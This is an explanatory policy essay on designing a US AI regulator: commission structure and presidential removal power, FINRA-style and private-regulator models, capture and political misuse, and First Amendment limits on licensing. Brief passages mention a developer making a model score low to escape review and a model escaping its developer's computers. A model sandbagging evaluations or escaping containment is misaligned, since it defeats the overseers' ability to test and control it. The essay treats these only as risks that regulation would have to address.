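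Congress can still make a commission harder for the president to control. It can require the Senate to confirm each member, set a quorum (a minimum number of members present), or require more than a bare majority for decisions. Suppose a five-member AI commission has three members from the president's party and needs four votes to approve a model. Those three would need at least one opposition vote. The president could dismiss both opposition members, but the remaining three could not approve a model until the Senate confirmed a fourth member.

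The same rule can also leave a commission unable to act. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump had dismissed one of its members, Gwynne Wilcox, leaving it without a quorum. If an AI commission lost its quorum under a licensing law, no new model could go on the market, whereas under a law that only let it object to new models, it could not stop any of them.

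Congress may also be unable to take back powers it gives to an agency under the president's control. Justice Gorsuch noted that a president would probably veto a bill revoking those powers, so Congress might need a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto. An AI law could avoid this problem with a sunset clause, which ends the agency's powers on a set date unless Congress renews them.

### Proposals for a commission

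Some people still want a commission, including Cass Sunstein, a law professor who under President Obama ran the White House office that reviews federal rules. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026), published on September 11, contains sixteen short notes on its design. He favors five members, because a group deliberates more and brings in more points of view than a single head. The commission would have power to investigate companies, demand regular reports, write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. It might also have to report on AI's dangers within 90 days of its creation, perhaps in public and classified versions.

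Sunstein thinks the commission should in principle be independent, but that Congress probably lacks the constitutional power to make it so. He suggests that a president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, though a president who broke it might lose some support. Sunstein is undecided about whether to license AI models and whether to make AI companies pay for the commission, both of which other proposals treat as central.

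The day before, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat in the House, had called for a federal agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes" (Khanna, 2026). He wants developers to get certified as able to contain their models before releasing them. Containment would include kill switches and a requirement for human permission before a model is rewritten. Releasing an uncertified model would be a crime, and companies would have to insure AI agents that act on the open internet.

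A commission runs nuclear regulation, one of Khanna's two examples, while a single administrator inside the Transportation Department runs the other, the FAA. The choice between a commission and a single administrator mattered more when commissioners had protection from dismissal. A commission would still make it harder for a president to hide an order to clear a dangerous model, because its members vote and can publish dissents.

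### How FINRA works

Many executives prefer an industry-funded body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit corporation that regulates American brokerage firms. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public has to join. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine them or bar people from the industry.

The firms that FINRA regulates fund it through fees based on their income, staff and trading. Because FINRA does not depend on annual appropriations from Congress, it can afford a budget of more than $1 billion a year. Its rules require board members from outside the industry to outnumber those from inside it.

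The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. Most changes to FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can also change the rules itself. It hears appeals from firms that FINRA punishes, and a firm that loses its appeal to the SEC can go to a federal appeals court.

Government supervision of a private regulator is partly a constitutional requirement, because Congress cannot give a private body unchecked power over other companies. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA, a private regulator, from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expulsion would put the firm out of business. An AI body built like FINRA would probably need a government agency to review any order that kept a company's main product off the market.

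A FINRA-style design adds a step between the White House and the evaluators but does not make them independent of it. A president could still dismiss the supervising agency's heads and appoint people who would reverse the evaluators' decisions.

### The plan to copy FINRA

On July 14, 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed such a body for AI, the Frontier AI Standards Body, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

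The body would define a frontier model by its benchmark scores rather than by the computation used to train it. This would avoid the outdated thresholds in state laws, though a developer might make a model score low to escape review. The body would update its tests about every three months and eventually write secret ones, so that companies could not train their models to pass. Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

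Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, for a regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the version published by Claims Journal, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it. Officials had not settled how the regulator would test models, who would pay for it or what the SEC's role would be. The SEC was an odd choice of supervisor because OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet publicly traded and the SEC's staff mostly knew about finance.

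The plan appealed to companies because it promised published procedures after the government's sudden interventions that summer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all wanted outside testing and a body that could limit access to dangerous models. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, opposed government approval of models, which he thought was holding America back against China.

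Under the Treasury's proposal as of mid-September, the regulator would report to a Treasury official instead of the SEC, according to Gadinis (2026) in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. That would put it closer to the president, since a Treasury official answers to a member of the cabinet. The voluntary accord that Trump and six companies signed later that month did not create a regulator.

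### Advice on the design

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy consider a FINRA-style body reasonable if its designers settle a few matters at the start (*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Council on Foreign Relations). Vinh Nguyen has held a senior AI post at the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi has held one at NIST.

Their main worry is that the regulator would depend on money from the companies it regulates. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. Many received the highest rating, but more than 90 percent of the top-rated subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 were later downgraded to junk. The problem could be worse for AI because there are so few companies. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, has more than 3,000 member firms. If five AI developers split a regulator's costs equally,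 each would provide 20 percent of its budget.

Nguyen and colleagues would separate three jobs. Only funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment and software, which every evaluator would use so that results were comparable. Public-interest institutions would do the testing. For example, RAND, a research organization with experience of classified work, could work with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which specializes in civil rights. Each company would have to commit both funding and access to its models for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. The access would include models that the company uses only internally.

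The agency would face a greater secrecy problem than FINRA ever has, because a list of the ways each leading model could help an attacker would be a prime target for foreign spies. Intelligence officials could classify the whole list, but then developers and the public would learn little. Nguyen and colleagues propose publishing ratings, giving developers confidential findings, and classifying details of the most dangerous abilities. A small group of intelligence officials would advise on threats but would not write the tests.

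The proposed body would certify a company's procedures and ongoing monitoring instead of a model's score on one day, because tests are still unreliable. It would also reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, since other countries are unlikely to trust a body that American companies control.

These rules would reduce the companies' influence, but they do not specify where the neutral funding would come from. Congress is the obvious source, but it has given the federal testing center very little. Compulsory fees set by law might be more practical. The NRC already collects most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and a company cannot withhold its fee because it dislikes a decision.

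### Competing private regulators

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy researcher who advised the White House on AI later that year, proposes several private regulators instead of one. He argues that a single regulator would adapt too slowly and tend to make its rules more complicated and costly.

Under the scheme, a government commission licenses private regulators that have the necessary skills and are independent of the industry. Each regulator publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer may do without a regulator, but if it chooses one, the regulator audits it every year. A certified developer gets a "safe harbor", meaning that people cannot sue it for harm that others cause by misusing its models. It loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. People can also sue if a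 model escapes from the developer's own computers and does harm.

Ball compares AI with the telephone network. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company just because a criminal used its lines, and Ball thinks courts are unsuited to deciding what an AI developer should have foreseen. He also suggests a weaker form of legal protection for developers, which would end when property damage exceeds a limit such as $500 million.

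Developers might be tempted to choose the most lenient regulator. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's license, and every developer that regulator had certified would lose its safe harbor. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid regulators that served careless companies.

Revoking a regulator's license may be too severe a penalty to use. If one regulator certified four of the five largest developers, revoking its license would expose all four to lawsuits because of a failure at one of them. The commission might hesitate to do that, and the developers would know it. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002, after the Enron scandal, left only four large accounting firms, and governments have since been reluctant to lose another.

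The scheme also depends on developers wanting the safe harbor. Suppose a company has a 2 percent chance each year of losing a $1 billion lawsuit over misuse. The protection is then worth about $20 million a year, and the company should join if certification costs less. A company that expects to win such lawsuits, or has too little money to pay damages, has much less reason to join. The riskiest developers may therefore stay out, and nothing in the scheme would stop them from releasing a model.

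Ball proposed his commission before *Slaughter*, and it would now probably answer to the president. His proposal to let Congress appoint some of its members has an older problem, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress cannot appoint officials who enforce federal law. But a president could do less harm through this commission than through a licensing agency, because if the commission revoked a license, developers would be exposed to lawsuits but their models would stay on the market.

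### Private standards without an AI agency

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that *Slaughter* makes a trustworthy federal AI regulator impossible because any official in charge of AI would work for the president. He points to Trump's statement in September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

Gadinis would build on what companies already do. For example, Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and the company once refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. But companies have no common written standard and no independent auditors to check that they follow one.

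His model is the way accounting standards are set. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards. The SEC refused to recognize the standards until the committee changed, and in 2001 a new board replaced the committee. Its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions require the board's standards. The United States uses a separate board of similar design, the Financial Accounting Standards Board.

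Private standards also depend heavily on government. The London committee reformed to get something it wanted from the SEC. American companies follow their board's standards because securities law requires them to, and the SEC can overrule the board. Politicians can also influence the board without using formal power. In March 2009, members of a House subcommittee told the board's chairman to relax a rule that made banks report large losses, and threatened to legislate if he did not. The board relaxed the rule three weeks later.

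American accounting firms supervised themselves by reviewing each other's work, but this system failed, and after Enron and WorldCom collapsed, Congress created a new body under the SEC in 2002 to inspect them. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, draws a similar lesson from finance. He accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but wants public oversight above them, and he warns against a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense.

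Gadinis's proposal could still improve on the present system by giving inspectors a common standard. But it cannot stop a company that ignores the standard unless a law requires compliance, and officials who answer to the president would have to enforce that law.

### Capture and political misuse

Designers of an AI agency have to guard against capture, in which the agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. They also have to guard against political misuse, in which a president uses the agency to punish some companies or reward others.

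An industry can capture its regulator without bribery, because regulators depend on companies for information and often hire from them or hope to work for them later. In AI, most of the people who can test a frontier model already work for developers. A captured agency may let dangerous products through, and may also write rules that only established companies can afford to follow.

Government agencies and private bodies can both fail to act on warnings. Allen Stanford, a Texas financier, ran a fraud of about $7 billion until 2009. A review commissioned by FINRA, a private regulator, found that the organization had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. The SEC, a government agency, did no better, although its examiners had suspected a fraud since 1997. The case gives little support to the idea that moving a regulator inside the government makes it more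 alert.

Events in 2026 make political misuse a serious concern. *AI Commission Co-Chair Foushee Slams Pentagon Pressure on Anthropic Over Mass Surveillance* (2026), from the Office of Representative Valerie Foushee, cites February reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pressing Anthropic over the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to the Center for American Progress, the government then acted against Anthropic for trying to negotiate its contract for classified work, and OpenAI signed its own contract the next day. Less than four months later, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. Representative Bennie Thompson, a Mississippi Democrat, complained to CyberScoop that political appointees were making such decisions instead of experts.

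None of this proves that the export controls were retaliation. Officials had a security concern, and they also asked OpenAI to limit a release. There is stronger evidence that the process was arbitrary. Arbitrary decisions are harmful even without retaliation, because companies that cannot predict them have a reason to please the officials who make them.

*What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* warns that unexplained export controls would make companies delay useful models. It also suggests that the same controls might benefit Anthropic in the long run, even though the company was their target, because they set a precedent for the licensing that its regulatory strategy favored.

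An agency is better protected against political misuse if it is distant from the White House, and against capture if it is distant from the industry. A publicly funded independent commission would have offered both protections if *Slaughter* had left such commissions intact. Now any body that can block a model answers to the president in some way, so industry funding adds a risk of capture without removing the political risk. The best argument for a FINRA-style body is that it could hire enough skilled people, but a government agency funded by compulsory fees could do that too.

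Whether capture or political misuse is the greater danger depends on the agency's purpose and powers. Capture is the greater threat if the agency exists mainly to stop catastrophes, because a captured agency would approve models that it should block. If officials can block any model without explaining why, political misuse is worse, because they could ruin a company in weeks. Written standards, published reasons and a second team that repeats the tests help against both. A president can still dismiss the agency's head, but the replacement would have to explain in court why a model that recently failed the tests has now passed.

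### The First Amendment objection

Opponents of licensing could also argue that it violates freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to "prior restraints", in which the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards, and requiring a license to release a model looks like one. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how far this objection applies. Mark and Scher take it seriously even though they want strong controls on dangerous AI and Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence.

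Who would control the agency depends partly on what the government restricts. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A federal court held that his source code was speech, because people could read it and discuss the ideas in it. An appeals court agreed, but its ruling did not cover object code, the form of a program that only machines read, and it never became binding precedent.

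Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss in ordinary programming languages, but probably not model weights, because nobody uses trillions of numbers to express an idea to another person. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose design is partly expressive even though its elevator shafts and fire exits are not. Critics could reply that a language model's whole function is to produce language, so nobody can separate the machinery from the expression.

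Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are protected speech. The Supreme Court has protected people's right to receive foreign propaganda, so the law can protect listeners even where the speaker has no rights. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people create with a model, as they protect other speech made with a tool, without giving the model any rights. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, that a chatbot's output was speech.

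Even if releasing a model counts as speech, the government may be able to require a license. Courts presume that a direct ban on publishing is unconstitutional, and allow it only when publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They are more tolerant of administrative review under fair procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state could review films before cinemas showed them, but only if the censor decided quickly and had to prove that a film was unprotected, and a court could promptly review the decision. Mark and Scher think an approval system for AI models would probably survive on the same basis, whether the developer publishes the weights or offers access through its own servers.

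The objection is much stronger against controls on research. Some people have proposed classifying dangerous AI discoveries the way the government classifies nuclear weapons designs. This would stop scientists from publishing ideas, so courts would apply the stricter test. Licensing would also be open to challenge if officials refused a model because of the political opinions in its answers. It would be much easier to defend if they tested whether the model could break into a hospital's computers.

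The First Amendment therefore affects how Congress could license models more than whether it could. A bill has a good chance of surviving in court if it sets a fixed deadline, publishes its criteria and provides quick access to a judge, but not if it allows secret review with no time limit. Mark and Scher expect administrative law to cause more trouble, because rulemaking is slow and courts would require clear authority from Congress for such a large new power.
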